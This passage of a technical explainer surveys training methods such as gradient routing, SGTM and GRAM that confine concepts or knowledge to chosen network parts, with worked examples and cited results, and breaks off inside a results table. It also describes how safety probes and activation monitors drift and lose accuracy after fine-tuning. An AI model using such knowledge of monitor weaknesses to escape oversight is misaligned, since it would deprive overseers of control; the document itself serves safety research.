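# Training methods that keep goal-relevant concepts in known, stable places inside a neural network

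## Why a concept's place in a network matters, and why training moves it

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, from a few thousand in a toy network to many billions in a large language model. Training sets these numbers automatically, from examples. Developers choose the examples and the outputs they want, but not which parameters will hold what the network learns about diamonds or viruses. Ordinary training also does nothing to keep that learning in one place afterwards.

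Some researchers have proposed training methods that would fix a concept's location in advance, mostly for AI safety. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, point out that standard training works on inputs and outputs without regard to the mechanism between them. Yet that mechanism determines whether a network contains dangerous capabilities and whether its goals carry over reliably to situations unlike its training. An engineer who knew where a network held the concepts its goals depend on could monitor that place or switch it off, as long as the concepts stayed there.

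### Parameters, hidden states and probes

Training starts from random parameters and a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. A language model's loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Calculus supplies, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone moved a little. The list of these rates is the gradient, and gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

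θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times. Along the way, engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Developers usually then fine-tune the working network, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples.

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. These numbers are called activations, and the list that one layer produces for one input is called a hidden state. Even a small language model can have several hundred entries in its hidden state, but a concept seldom has its own entry. It more often corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many entries. The hidden state extends further along that direction when the concept is more strongly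 present.

A linear probe measures how far a network's hidden state extends in a direction that represents a concept. If h is the hidden state and v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the probe returns the sum v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …, and the concept counts as present if this score is above some threshold. To find v, a researcher collects hidden states for labeled examples and fits the direction that best separates the two classes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) did this for truth, with 1,600 statements about translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts, half of them true. On statements not used for fitting, the probes scored an AUC of 0.947 for the language model Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

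The best place to read a concept differs by concept and by model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) fitted probes at every layer of two small language models, in which nobody had assigned concepts to layers, and looked for the layer where the reading rose most sharply. In Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was layer 14 for toxicity and layer 1 for truthfulness.

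A good probe score shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained a small language model so that probes could read chosen content from its hidden states almost perfectly. Altering those hidden states directly barely changed the model's behavior.

### Knowledge, behavior, and the concept a goal refers to

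An agent that has learned to reach diamonds has an internal representation that distinguishes them from other objects, and where the agent goes depends on that representation. If further training broadened the representation to cover any shiny object, the agent would pursue different things, even if it still planned routes in the same way. A concept is goal-relevant if what the system pursues or avoids depends on it. The concept is localized if it depends on a known, limited part of the network and little else, and stable if the same part still represents it at later checkpoints.

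Most experiments localize something other than a goal-relevant concept. Cloud and colleagues tried one method on several targets. They confined what a language model learned from twenty virology-related words to a fixed block of parameters. This is knowledge, which a system can have or lack whatever its goals are. In a small grid world, they trained an agent with two modules, one for walking to a diamond and one for walking to a ghost. This is behavior, which seems much closer to a goal. But each module received the whole grid as input, so the ghost module could also represent where the diamond was, and localizing the walk to the diamond did not ensure that the concept of a diamond was localized.

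One experiment localized a concept by tying "California" to a single entry of a language model's hidden state. Raising that entry steered the model toward text about California. But a model that predicts text does not pursue California, so the concept was not goal-relevant in the sense above. A complete experiment would take a system with a recognizable goal, localize the concept the goal refers to, and show that changing the network at that location changes how the system pursues the goal.

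Behavior and internal representations can also change at different speeds. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behavior during fine-tuning from slower drift in the representations. A network that has stopped doing something may therefore still contain most of what it needs to do it.

### A worked example of drift

Suppose a probe reads direction v = (1, 0) in a two-dimensional activation space. For some input, the network represents "diamond" along that direction with strength 2, so the activation is h = (2, 0). The probe returns v·h = 2, which is above its threshold of 1.5, so it detects a diamond.

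Now training continues, and the concept moves to a direction 60 degrees away at the same strength. The hidden state becomes h = (1, √3), whose length is still 2. The old probe returns

v·h = 2 cos 60° = 1

and reports no diamond. A new probe along the new direction would return 2. Had the concept moved by 90 degrees, the old probe would have returned 0.

Moving a concept doesn't change the network's outputs if the layers that read the concept change to match. Suppose the next layer multiplies the hidden state h by a weight matrix W, so that it receives Wh. If every hidden state is rotated by a rotation R, and the weights are rotated the opposite way to WRᵀ, the next layer receives WRᵀRh. This equals Wh, because RᵀR cancels out. The outputs and the loss stay the same, so if updates made for unrelated reasons move a concept in this way, the loss produces no gradient to move it back.

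Drift in real networks involves more than rotation. Dingeto kept training small models and found that probes fitted beforehand fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, although the information remained recoverable. A correction that rotated, stretched and shifted the hidden states restored the probes' performance, while rotation alone recovered about half of what was lost. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that probes refitted during fine-tuning turned by up to about 90 degrees while the two classes stayed separable, though in that study the probe was part of the training signal.

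Routine updates have this effect too. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for four safety-related properties, such as harmful requests and private data, and retested them after the models were updated. Fine-tuning cut the probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the kind of fine-tuning. Quantization, which stores the same model at lower numerical precision, did so in 1 to 3 percent. Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the signal had mostly moved rather than vanished.

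### Why searching afterwards is the weaker position

A large body of research looks for concepts in a network after training, and some of it works well. But the loss depends on the network's outputs, not on where the network computes them. One network may store a fact in a single block of parameters, while another with equal loss stores it in three redundant copies or spreads it thinly across nearly all its parameters. Searching after training therefore relies on a tidy arrangement that training did not require.

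Researchers disagree about how compactly ordinary networks store knowledge and capabilities. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023) supports the compact view. It describes a search of GPT-2 models for small sets of weights whose removal would suppress a chosen group of 11 to 40 facts, such as "a house is a building." The sets found made up about 1.4 percent of the weights searched. For facts drawn from the WordNet database, removing these sets raised perplexity (a measure of a model's uncertainty, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among) by 591 on average on the chosen facts and by 0.5 on ordinary text. Removing the same number of random weights raised it by 24 and 2.2, respectively. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar claim about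 whole capabilities, based on removing them by disabling selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one word position to another.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) collects several contrary results. Hase and colleagues (2023) and Lee and colleagues (2025) found that success in editing or removing a fact does not come from targeting the parameters that localization methods identify. Chang and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons these methods identify are largely shared among many memorized passages. Cloud and colleagues add that models can very quickly relearn a concept that researchers have pruned from them.

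These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bayazit and colleagues trained their search to find weights whose removal would break recall of a fact. Removing weights can break recall even if the fact isn't stored in them. Their result is therefore good evidence that recall can depend on a small set of weights, but weaker evidence that the fact is stored in those weights and nowhere else, as localization requires.

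Researchers who search an ordinary network for a piece of knowledge have no known location to check their results against, and comparing two methods' results shows only whether they agree. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling where models stored facts during training. They divided the profiles of 1,200 fictitious people from an existing synthetic dataset into six groups, and trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters so that each group's personal details could update only its own randomly scattered 5 percent of the eligible parameters. They then applied three leading methods for "unlearning", the removal of knowledge from a trained model, and checked whether those methods changed the weights that held the facts. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored an AUC of 0.515, barely better than changing weights indiscriminately. Judged by the model's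 outputs, the same method removed the addresses almost as well as one that was given their true location.

The method given the true location scored 0.915, which is unsurprising. A more informative result came when the researchers trained the models again on other people's details and tried to recover the deleted addresses. The informed method leaked least, even though its unlearning procedure was very simple. (For phone numbers and driver's licenses, the best uninformed method held up equally well.) The comparison is somewhat harsh on the search methods, because ordinary training may not scatter a fact over random individual weights, and the method that scored 0.515 does not try to locate anything. But the two methods that restrict their edits to likely components did no better, and Boglioni and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks may not store information very locally, so it may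 be preferable to confine sensitive material during training.

Further training can make even a correct map of a network outdated. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the components that a task depended on while they fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. These components changed substantially, even for tasks the models had mastered before fine-tuning. Attention components changed most, while the MLP components, which process each word position separately and which researchers associate with factual knowledge, stayed fairly stable. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to choose where a network stores facts, but less so for skills.

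Assigning a concept's place before training gives researchers a known location to check their results against. It does not guarantee that the concept will form only there or stay there, so researchers need to check both.

### Four tests

The usual way to check whether the chosen part of a network carries a concept is ablation, which means setting that part to zero and seeing whether what depended on it disappears. Reading the part with a probe leaves the network unchanged, but it can detect information the network never uses. Designated parameters are the set of parameters that a designer reserves in advance for a target, which may be a concept, capability or behavior. Ablating them should remove that target.

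It is harder to establish whether anything outside the part also carries the concept, because a spare copy may have no visible effect until someone revives it. A relearning test fine-tunes the ablated model on the removed material and records how fast the capability returns. Fast recovery suggests that something remained, but it may only mean that the material is easy to learn for a network that knows related things. The recovery speed should therefore be compared with how fast a network that never saw the material learns it. Bayazit and colleagues ran a milder check. After removing their subnetworks, they fine-tuned the models on a question-answering task, and the models still struggled with questions that needed the missing knowledge.

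Restricting where a network can learn can make it worse at everything, and ablating the designated parameters can damage other abilities that depend on them. The fair way to measure this lost capability is to compare the network with an ordinary one of the same size, trained on the same data.

Testing whether the placement lasts means repeating the checks at later checkpoints, after training that no longer enforces it. A good result at the end of the first training run is weak evidence that the placement will last. Dingeto kept chosen content readable by training small predictors alongside the model, but once he removed the predictors, the readability eroded within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

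Four families of training methods are common in this field. Gradient routing controls which parameters each training example can update. Modular architectures divide the network into blocks and assign them different work. Sparsity methods force most weights or activations to zero, so fewer parts of the network take part in each computation. Anchoring penalties add a term to the loss that grows as the network moves away from an earlier checkpoint. They can help keep a concept where it was in that checkpoint, but they don't control where that is.

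## How gradient routing assigns learning to chosen parameters

In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced, lets chosen examples change only some parameters, though the network still uses all of them to compute its output.

### The method step by step

In the forward pass of a training step, the network turns an input into an output. In the backward pass, an algorithm called backpropagation starts at the loss and works back through the layers to calculate the gradient. Gradient routing changes only the backward pass.

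The designer first labels each piece of data as forget data, whose effect the designer wants to confine, or retain data, which is everything else. The names come from research on removing knowledge, but a designer may also confine something in order to keep and watch it. A label can apply to a whole document, one episode of an agent's experience, or a single token (a word or part of one).

The designer then chooses the designated parameters, for instance a few dozen units in each of several layers. During training, every example runs forward through the whole network. On forget data, training then multiplies the gradient by a mask, a list of numbers that in the simplest case is 1 for the designated parameters and 0 for all others. With this mask, forget data update only the designated parameters. Retain data usually get a mask of ones and update the whole network, so the designated parameters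 also learn from retain data.

These labels are attached to examples rather than concepts, so to confine the concept of a diamond, a designer needs examples from which the network learns about diamonds and little else. Such examples are easy to find for a rare word, but hard to find for an object that appears in almost every scene an agent sees.

### An illustration with two parameters

Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and its output is a + b. The target is 1, both parameters start at 0, and a is the designated parameter. The loss is ½(a + b − 1)². Its derivative with respect to either parameter is a + b − 1, which is −1 at the start.

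Ordinary gradient descent moves both parameters, a and b, equally. With a step size of 0.1, each goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.18, and eventually settles at 0.5. Setting a to zero leaves an output of 0.5, so ablating it removes only half the capability.

With routing, the mask sets b's gradient to zero, so b stays at 0 while a rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19, and eventually to 1. The trained network gives the same output as it would without routing, but ablating a reduces that output to 0.

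A mask can also hold numbers other than 0 and 1. If the mask multiplies b's gradient by a weight α, then b moves α times as far as a, and training ends at

a = 1/(1 + α), b = α/(1 + α)

A weight of 0.5 gives a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, so a third of the capability stays in b. A weight of −0.5 gives a = 2 and b = −1. The sum is still 1, but ablating a now leaves an output of −1, which is further from the target than the untrained network's 0. The poor result after ablation here exaggerates how well training localized the capability, because part of the damage comes from the negative value b learned.

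Cloud and colleagues used negative weights in some of their language models and worried about a similar "internal tug of war" between the designated units and the rest. To check, they compared an ablated model with one that had never seen the forget data. If the tug of war explained the damage, the ablated model should have done worst on the routed words. Instead, its loss was lower than the other model's on those words and higher on the rest of the forget data. They call these measurements preliminary and the learning dynamics an open question.

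The illustration also leaves out retain data. In a real network, b would keep learning other things, some of which might help with the forget data.

### The formula and the line of code

Backpropagation treats a network as a graph. Each node is a quantity that the network computes, and an edge runs from one node to another when the second uses the first directly. The last node is the loss L. Write Dᵢ(v) for the routed derivative of the loss with respect to node v on data point i. Cloud and colleagues define it by starting at the loss and working backwards:

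Dᵢ(L) = 1

Dᵢ(v) = Σ αᵢ(v,u) · Dᵢ(u) · ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over every node u that takes v as a direct input. The term ∂u/∂v is the rate at which u changes with v, evaluated on data point i. Dᵢ(u) is the routed derivative already calculated for u, and αᵢ(v,u) is the mask weight the designer assigns to the edge from v to u for that data point. If every weight is 1, the formula is the ordinary chain rule, and training is unchanged.

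In the two-parameter illustration, let y = a + b be the output node. Then D(y) = y − 1, because y feeds only the loss. The edge from a to y has weight 1, which gives D(a) = y − 1. The edge from b to y has weight 0, so D(b) = 0.

Programmers can implement this with one line in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. Here act is the list of activations that a layer has just produced, and x is what the next layer receives:

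`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

The function detach() returns the same numbers, but the backward pass treats them as constants. The two terms add up to act for any mask, so the forward pass doesn't change. The gradient flows only through the first term, where it is multiplied by the mask. Where the mask is 0, no gradient passes, which is called a stop-gradient.

In principle, every data point could have its own weight on every edge, but this would take an enormous amount of memory. Cloud and colleagues avoid this by masking only a few layers and giving all data points in a group the same mask. The extra arithmetic is then negligible compared with the network's usual matrix multiplications.

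### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. The inputs were 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. An encoder turned each image into 32 numbers, and a decoder turned these back into an image. The researchers routed digits 0 to 4 to the top 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the bottom 16.

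To test whether the two halves of the code had specialized, they trained two more decoders, called certificates. Each certificate learned to reconstruct all ten digits from only one half of the code, without influencing the encoder. If the main decoder can reconstruct a 3 but the bottom-half certificate can't, the information about that 3 is probably missing from the bottom half. This is a stricter test than a linear probe because each certificate is a three-layer network, which can pick up information in more complicated forms.

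Labels alone would not have produced a split. When the researchers trained an ordinary autoencoder on only digits 5 to 9, a certificate could reconstruct digits 0 to 4 from its code just as well, though the encoder had never seen them, because the strokes and loops that describe a 6 also describe a 2. The researchers therefore added an L1 penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the code, which pushes each number toward zero unless it improves the reconstruction. On an image of a 2, the bottom half of the code gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so the penalty can push it toward zero unopposed. A second penalty discouraged correlation between the halves, but it helped only a little.

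The table shows the bottom-half certificate's average error per pixel over 20 runs. A successful split produces a high error on digits 0 to 4 and a low error on digits 5 to 9.

| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing without the correlation penalty | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing without either penalty | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
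| Neither routing nor penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| L1 penalty, no routing, trained on 5–9 only | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and both penalties, the certificate produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so it had almost no information to tell them apart. Oddly, routing without penalties made the bottom half useless for every digit. When the researchers gave each group of digits its own main decoder and again left out the penalties, the bottom half instead became useful for every digit (0.09 and 0.08).

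Not all of the separation can be credited to routing. In the last row of the table, an L1 penalty and a filtered dataset gave much of the same separation, though that encoder handled only half the digits. Routing did better than this comparison suggests in a harder test, where digits 0 to 4 could update the whole code and only digits 5 to 9 stayed confined. With a stronger penalty on the bottom half, the certificate's errors were 0.23 and 0.13, so some separation remained even though training on the unwanted digits updated that half directly.

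Cloud and colleagues found similar figures for most other ways of dividing the digits, and also split the code into ten parts, one per digit. The reconstructions differed less strikingly than in the main experiment. The researchers describe the separation as "unnatural" for this task, which is why it needed such heavy penalties. They repeated the experiment on a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 classes. Routing again separated the two halves, but classification accuracy fell significantly, and brief checks suggested that the routing caused the drop, not the penalty.

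### One dimension for "California"

For the second demonstration, the researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers from scratch on about 5.9 billion tokens of educational web text. Models of this kind pass information between layers through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and updates by addition.

The researchers wanted one entry, or dimension, of the residual stream to represent California. Whenever the next token in the training text was "California", they blocked the gradient at the outputs of layers 6 to 18 in every dimension except the first. In those layers, the model could learn to predict the word only by changing what it wrote into that first dimension. The model trained normally on all other tokens.

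A language model stores an output vector for each token in its vocabulary and gives higher scores to tokens whose vectors point the same way as the final state of the residual stream. The researchers ranked the whole vocabulary by how closely each token's vector aligned with the chosen dimension. "California" came first, followed by two variants of the word and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona, Sacramento and "Los". Further down were Yosemite, Hollywood, Schwarzenegger and almonds, none of which had a mask. Cloud and colleagues see this as evidence of absorption, a proposed effect in which unlabeled examples also come to update mainly the designated part.

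The ranking shows that the dimension captured more than one word, but the concept it captured is not sharply defined. Massachusetts ranked 16th, well ahead of Fresno at 32nd. Japan came directly after Fresno, and China directly before Berkeley. The top 300 also contained "timeout", "villain" and "argument". The dimension seems to stand for something like "a place, especially an American state, and above all California". Some of this overlap would probably occur even without absorption, because language models tend to give similar output vectors to words that appear in similar contexts.

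To steer the model, the researchers added −30 to only the chosen dimension after layer 10. (The number is negative because the concept happened to form on the negative side of the axis.) Ordinary steering methods add a vector, found after training, with a separate value for every dimension, but here one number was enough. California came up in none of the five passages generated without steering and in four of the five generated with it, on subjects such as farming and state education budgets. The other steered passage was about the vagus nerve. The steered text was also rather garbled, and included the claim that California wine was the third largest industry in Florida.

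Five samples are a small test, and Cloud and colleagues did not report what happens when the dimension is set to zero. Steering shows that the dimension can make the model write about California, but localization requires that the model be unable to do so without it, which steering does not test. The last layer had no mask, and the mask on the other layers applied only where the model was about to predict the word "California", so every layer could learn about the state from sentences that discussed it.

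### Masking activations or masking parameters

Both demonstrations mask activations, which has two side effects that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set out to avoid in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The first is that weights after the masked activation still learn from forget data. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies its input by a weight w to get an activation h, then adds u·h to the output. A stop-gradient on h protects w, because the path from the loss to w runs through h, but the path to u does not, so u keeps learning.

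A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are two such units, one designated and one not, both starting with w = 1 and u = 0. The input is 1 and the target is again 1. If we mask the activation of the undesignated unit and train in small steps, that unit still supplies about 0.465 of the output after training, so ablating the designated unit removes only slightly more than half the capability. In a large language model, the down-projection weights correspond to u.

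The other side effect is that the mask distorts gradients in the layers before it. Backpropagation reaches early layers through later ones, so zeroing part of the gradient at a middle layer also removes part of what the earlier layers receive. The gradient for designated parameters in those earlier layers then no longer describes how they affect the loss.

Shilov and colleagues mask parameters instead, in a variant called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. They calculate the full gradient on forget data, then set it to zero for the undesignated parameters just before the update. This protects both w and u and gives the designated parameters their correct gradients. In their own comparison, SGTM separated the forget data from the rest better than activation masking did. Activation masks still have the practical advantage that they can treat neighboring tokens differently. Software normally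 adds up a parameter's gradient over all the tokens in a batch, after which one token's contribution can't be masked separately.

The choice of layers also matters, because any layer without a mask can learn from the forget data. Cloud and colleagues masked only some layers. To remove knowledge, they designated MLP components, citing earlier evidence that language models store facts there. They also tried designating attention heads, but ablating these damaged the model's performance on other text. Shilov and colleagues still designated a small share of both components in every layer. In a model with 254 million parameters, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units per layer. They designated both the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit, so ablation removes the whole unit.

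### Why a zero gradient is not a zero update

With plain gradient descent, a parameter whose gradient is zero stays where it is. But most developers train large networks with Adam, an optimizer that remembers earlier gradients. For each parameter θ with current gradient g, Adam keeps two running averages, m and s. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the version known as AdamW does the following:

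m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m/(√s + ε) − ηλθ

The average m, called momentum, smooths the direction of movement. Dividing by √s evens out the step size between parameters with large and small gradients, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and λ sets its strength.

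If a mask sets g to zero, m shrinks gradually, so the supposedly frozen parameters keep moving. With the values Shilov and colleagues used, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, a parameter that had been moving steadily still takes steps about 45 percent as large after ten updates with no gradient. This movement comes from earlier examples, so it doesn't by itself store information from the forget data in the wrong parameters.

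Weight decay is a greater danger to the designated parameters, especially if forget data are rare, because it can gradually erase what training has localized there. Shilov and colleagues trained their smaller models with a peak learning rate η of 0.005 and a weight decay λ of 0.1. At those settings, each step shrinks a parameter by 0.05 percent, so a parameter that goes 1,000 steps without a gradient loses about 39 percent of its size.

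Adam also distorts the amount of learning. Suppose a parameter receives a gradient of constant size on one batch in four and zeros on the other three. The zeros reduce m to about a quarter of its usual value but √s only to about half, so the average step is about half the normal size. Over four batches, the parameter moves about twice as far as it would if the optimizer had skipped the three empty ones. Multiplying all of a parameter's gradients by a constant mask weight such as 0.1 has almost no effect on its updates, because the factor scales m and √s equally and cancels out.

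The remedy is to give each group of parameters its own optimizer and run it only on batches from which that group should learn. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called GRAM, which uses separate AdamW optimizers for the shared part of the network and for each removable module. The problem is most serious in designs like GRAM, where a whole batch comes from one kind of data. In the California experiment, by contrast, each training step covered 589,824 tokens, nearly all unmasked, so hardly any parameter would have had a gradient of exactly zero.

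### What the designer still has to guess

Gradient routing has no rule for choosing the masks. Cloud and colleagues compare the task to designing a network's architecture, which researchers do by intuition and small trial runs. The designated part needs enough capacity for what it has to learn, and the planned separation should not differ too much from the structure the network would naturally develop. They found that the results were sensitive to which data they routed, where they routed it, and what mask weights they used. This made it hard to balance removal of the forget data against performance on everything else.

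Their language-model experiments also chose masks token by token, without looking at the surrounding words. In one, the forget data were children's stories that mentioned trees or forests. The researchers set each word's mask by how much more often it appeared in those stories than in others. On a scale from 0 for full routing to 1 for none, "tree" got 0, "bird" got 0.585 and "fish" got 1. The word "bird" got the same value whether the bird was in a cage or a forest. Cloud and colleagues found this crude approach surprisingly effective, but they expect that some problems will need masks that depend on the whole passage. They also consider it an open problem how to choose data that will localize a broad capability.

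They also considered extending the California experiment to many concepts at once, each with its own place, which would make much more of a network readable. They suspect that straightforward attempts would lead to a high training loss.

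## Pretraining with removable modules: how complete the separation is and what it costs

Developers tested four other systems, dating from 2024 to mid-2026, mainly by removal, which the California experiment did not test. In each, a language model learns a subject at least partly in parameters that developers can later switch off. The developers then measure how well the rest of the model predicts text on that subject. All four systems localize knowledge rather than a goal-relevant concept.

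The natural comparison is data filtering, where developers discard the forget data and train a model on the rest. With perfect labels, filtering removes a subject about as completely as any training method can, and it needs no masks. Developers have two main reasons to localize a subject instead. They may want to keep it, either for some users or to monitor the part of the network that holds it. Their labels may also miss some of the forget data, which would then stay in the training set after filtering.

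### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues built the earliest of these systems by giving a model a removable part. The "expand" step adds new MLP units to a few layers of an untrained model. The "route" step trains the whole model, but on chosen forget tokens it lowers the learning rate of the original units in those layers, sometimes below zero. The "ablate" step deletes the new units, and very brief fine-tuning on retain data then recovers some of the lost performance.

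The researchers first tried this on a model with 28 million parameters. The forget data were the tree and forest stories mentioned earlier, about 20 percent of the training set. When some of these stories were unlabeled and so counted as retain data, Expand-Route-Ablate removed more than filtering did. But the model also got worse at all the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data they routed.

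The larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and the twenty virology-related words mentioned earlier. The designated parameters were 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting them raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The whole model relied on those units because ordinary text had updated them too, and no training step had required the model to work without them.

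Fine-tuning on web text for 32 steps undid most of this general damage. After brief retraining on two biology texts, the model's loss was still 0.182 above the original on biology, compared with 0.032 on web text. Excluding the twenty routed words lowered the biology figure only to 0.171, so the effect extended well beyond those words. Still, the remaining gap is modest, and it appeared only after a repair that a well-separated network wouldn't need.

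### SGTM: practice at working without the block

SGTM makes that repair unnecessary by including the final configuration in the training. Some of its training steps are deployment-configuration updates, which means that the designated parameters are switched off and the rest of the network learns to work alone. Shilov and colleagues combine these steps with the parameter masks described in the previous section. They sort the training data into three groups and treat each differently:

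| Data | Designated parameters during the forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled forget data | On | Designated only |
| Labeled retain data | Off | All others |
| Unlabeled data | On | All |

Their main experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. An existing classifier sorted the articles by topic, and biology made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. They treated a random 10 percent of the other articles as labeled retain data and left the rest unlabeled. For comparison, they trained two models on filtered data. The weak filter dropped only the biology articles, and the strict filter also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Since an article on medicine can contain plenty of biology, the labels had realistic errors.

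Raw loss is a poor measure of how much a training method hurts a model, because lowering loss from 3 to 2 takes far more training than lowering it from 10 to 9. A more useful measure is the compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute at which it reached the tested model's loss. If an ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and matched the tested model's final loss at step 9,500, the compute ratio is 0.95. Shilov and colleagues report the shortfall, here 5 percent, as a compute penalty. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

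| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General topics | 5% | −10% | −15% |

After the researchers deleted the designated parameters, the SGTM model predicted biology articles about as well as an ordinary model would with 1 percent of the training. Their paper gives the penalty on general topics, relative to the ordinary model, as 5 percent in some places and 6 percent in others. The penalty is larger relative to filtering, because the researchers used the freed compute to train the filtered models on extra general text, and those models did better than the ordinary one.

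The middle row of the table is harder to judge. Shilov and colleagues see it as a sign of robustness, since SGTM kept more knowledge of neighboring subjects than the strict filter and less biology than either filter. But SGTM also lost much more medicine and chemistry than the weak filter, while raising the biology penalty from 95 to 99 percent. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for a dangerous subject, where the last few percent may matter most, but it wouldn't be for most others.

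Some of the increase in loss on biology text could have been superficial, because an ablated model may give biology words extremely low probabilities that a trivial correction would fix. The researchers therefore fitted one correction per vocabulary token before measuring the loss. They also checked that the loss had risen across biology text in general, rather than on a few tokens. Repeating the experiment with articles on military topics produced similar results.

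SGTM reduces model performance much less than the earlier technique of masking activations. When Shilov and colleagues masked activations on the same task, the fully trained model was only about as good as a weakly filtered model that had completed 20 percent of its training.

The most important SGTM result for anyone who wants to keep a concept in a known place is in an appendix. Before ablation, with every parameter in use, the SGTM model had a compute penalty of 85 percent on biology. So the designated block never held much biology, and the method had mostly prevented the model from learning the subject. This matters a lot to a developer who wants to monitor the block or give trusted users access to it, but hardly at all to one who plans to delete it.

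A looser version did better on this point. It had four times as many designated MLP units, and forget data could update some shared weights, including the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input). Before ablation, the penalty on biology fell to 30 percent, and the model was within a few percent of an ordinary one on everything else. After ablation, the penalty on biology was 88 percent. Shilov and colleagues credit the looser masks, but the extra units may have helped as well.

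### GRAM: several modules in one model

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, extend this approach to several subjects at once. A developer could then switch on virology for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Roland and colleagues keep one large MLP in each layer, called the core, and add a small MLP for each specialist subject. If h is the hidden state that enters this part of a layer, the output is

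output = core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

where Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Three settings control the training:

- **Auxiliary spread (p_as).** A batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other shared parameters only with probability p_as.
- **Core robustness (p_cr).** A batch of general text always runs through the core and updates it. With probability p_cr, one randomly chosen module is also on and learns from the batch. The remaining general batches are deployment-configuration updates.
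- **Auxiliary factor (p_af).** This sets how often a subject's data appear in training, relative to their natural share.

Roland and colleagues calculate compute ratios from the learning curve of an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the data. They fit the curve

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

to the loss L after s training steps, where A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Solving for s gives the number of steps at which the ordinary model reached a given loss ℓ:

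S(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is S at the tested model's loss divided by S at the ordinary model's final loss. It can exceed 1 because the curve continues below the ordinary model's final loss.

To test the effects of the two probabilities, the researchers trained models with about 26 million parameters on children's stories with 48 labeled topics, four of which had modules. Raising p_as from 0 to 1 increased sharing and improved the compute ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was on. But it also raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose module was off, even though turning a module off is supposed to remove the model's ability on that topic.

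The effect of p_cr was less one-sided. At 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories by itself but 0.87 with a module switched on, because the modules had never learned from general stories and interfered with performance on them. At 1, the core depended on the modules and scored only 0.79 without them. Between about 0.4 and 0.8, it scored about 0.93 with or without a module.

The main comparison used p_as = 0.3 and p_cr = 0.5. It included filtered models, each trained on the general stories and at most one of the four topics, and an alternative based on LoRA adapters, explained below. The table shows average compute ratios.

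| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

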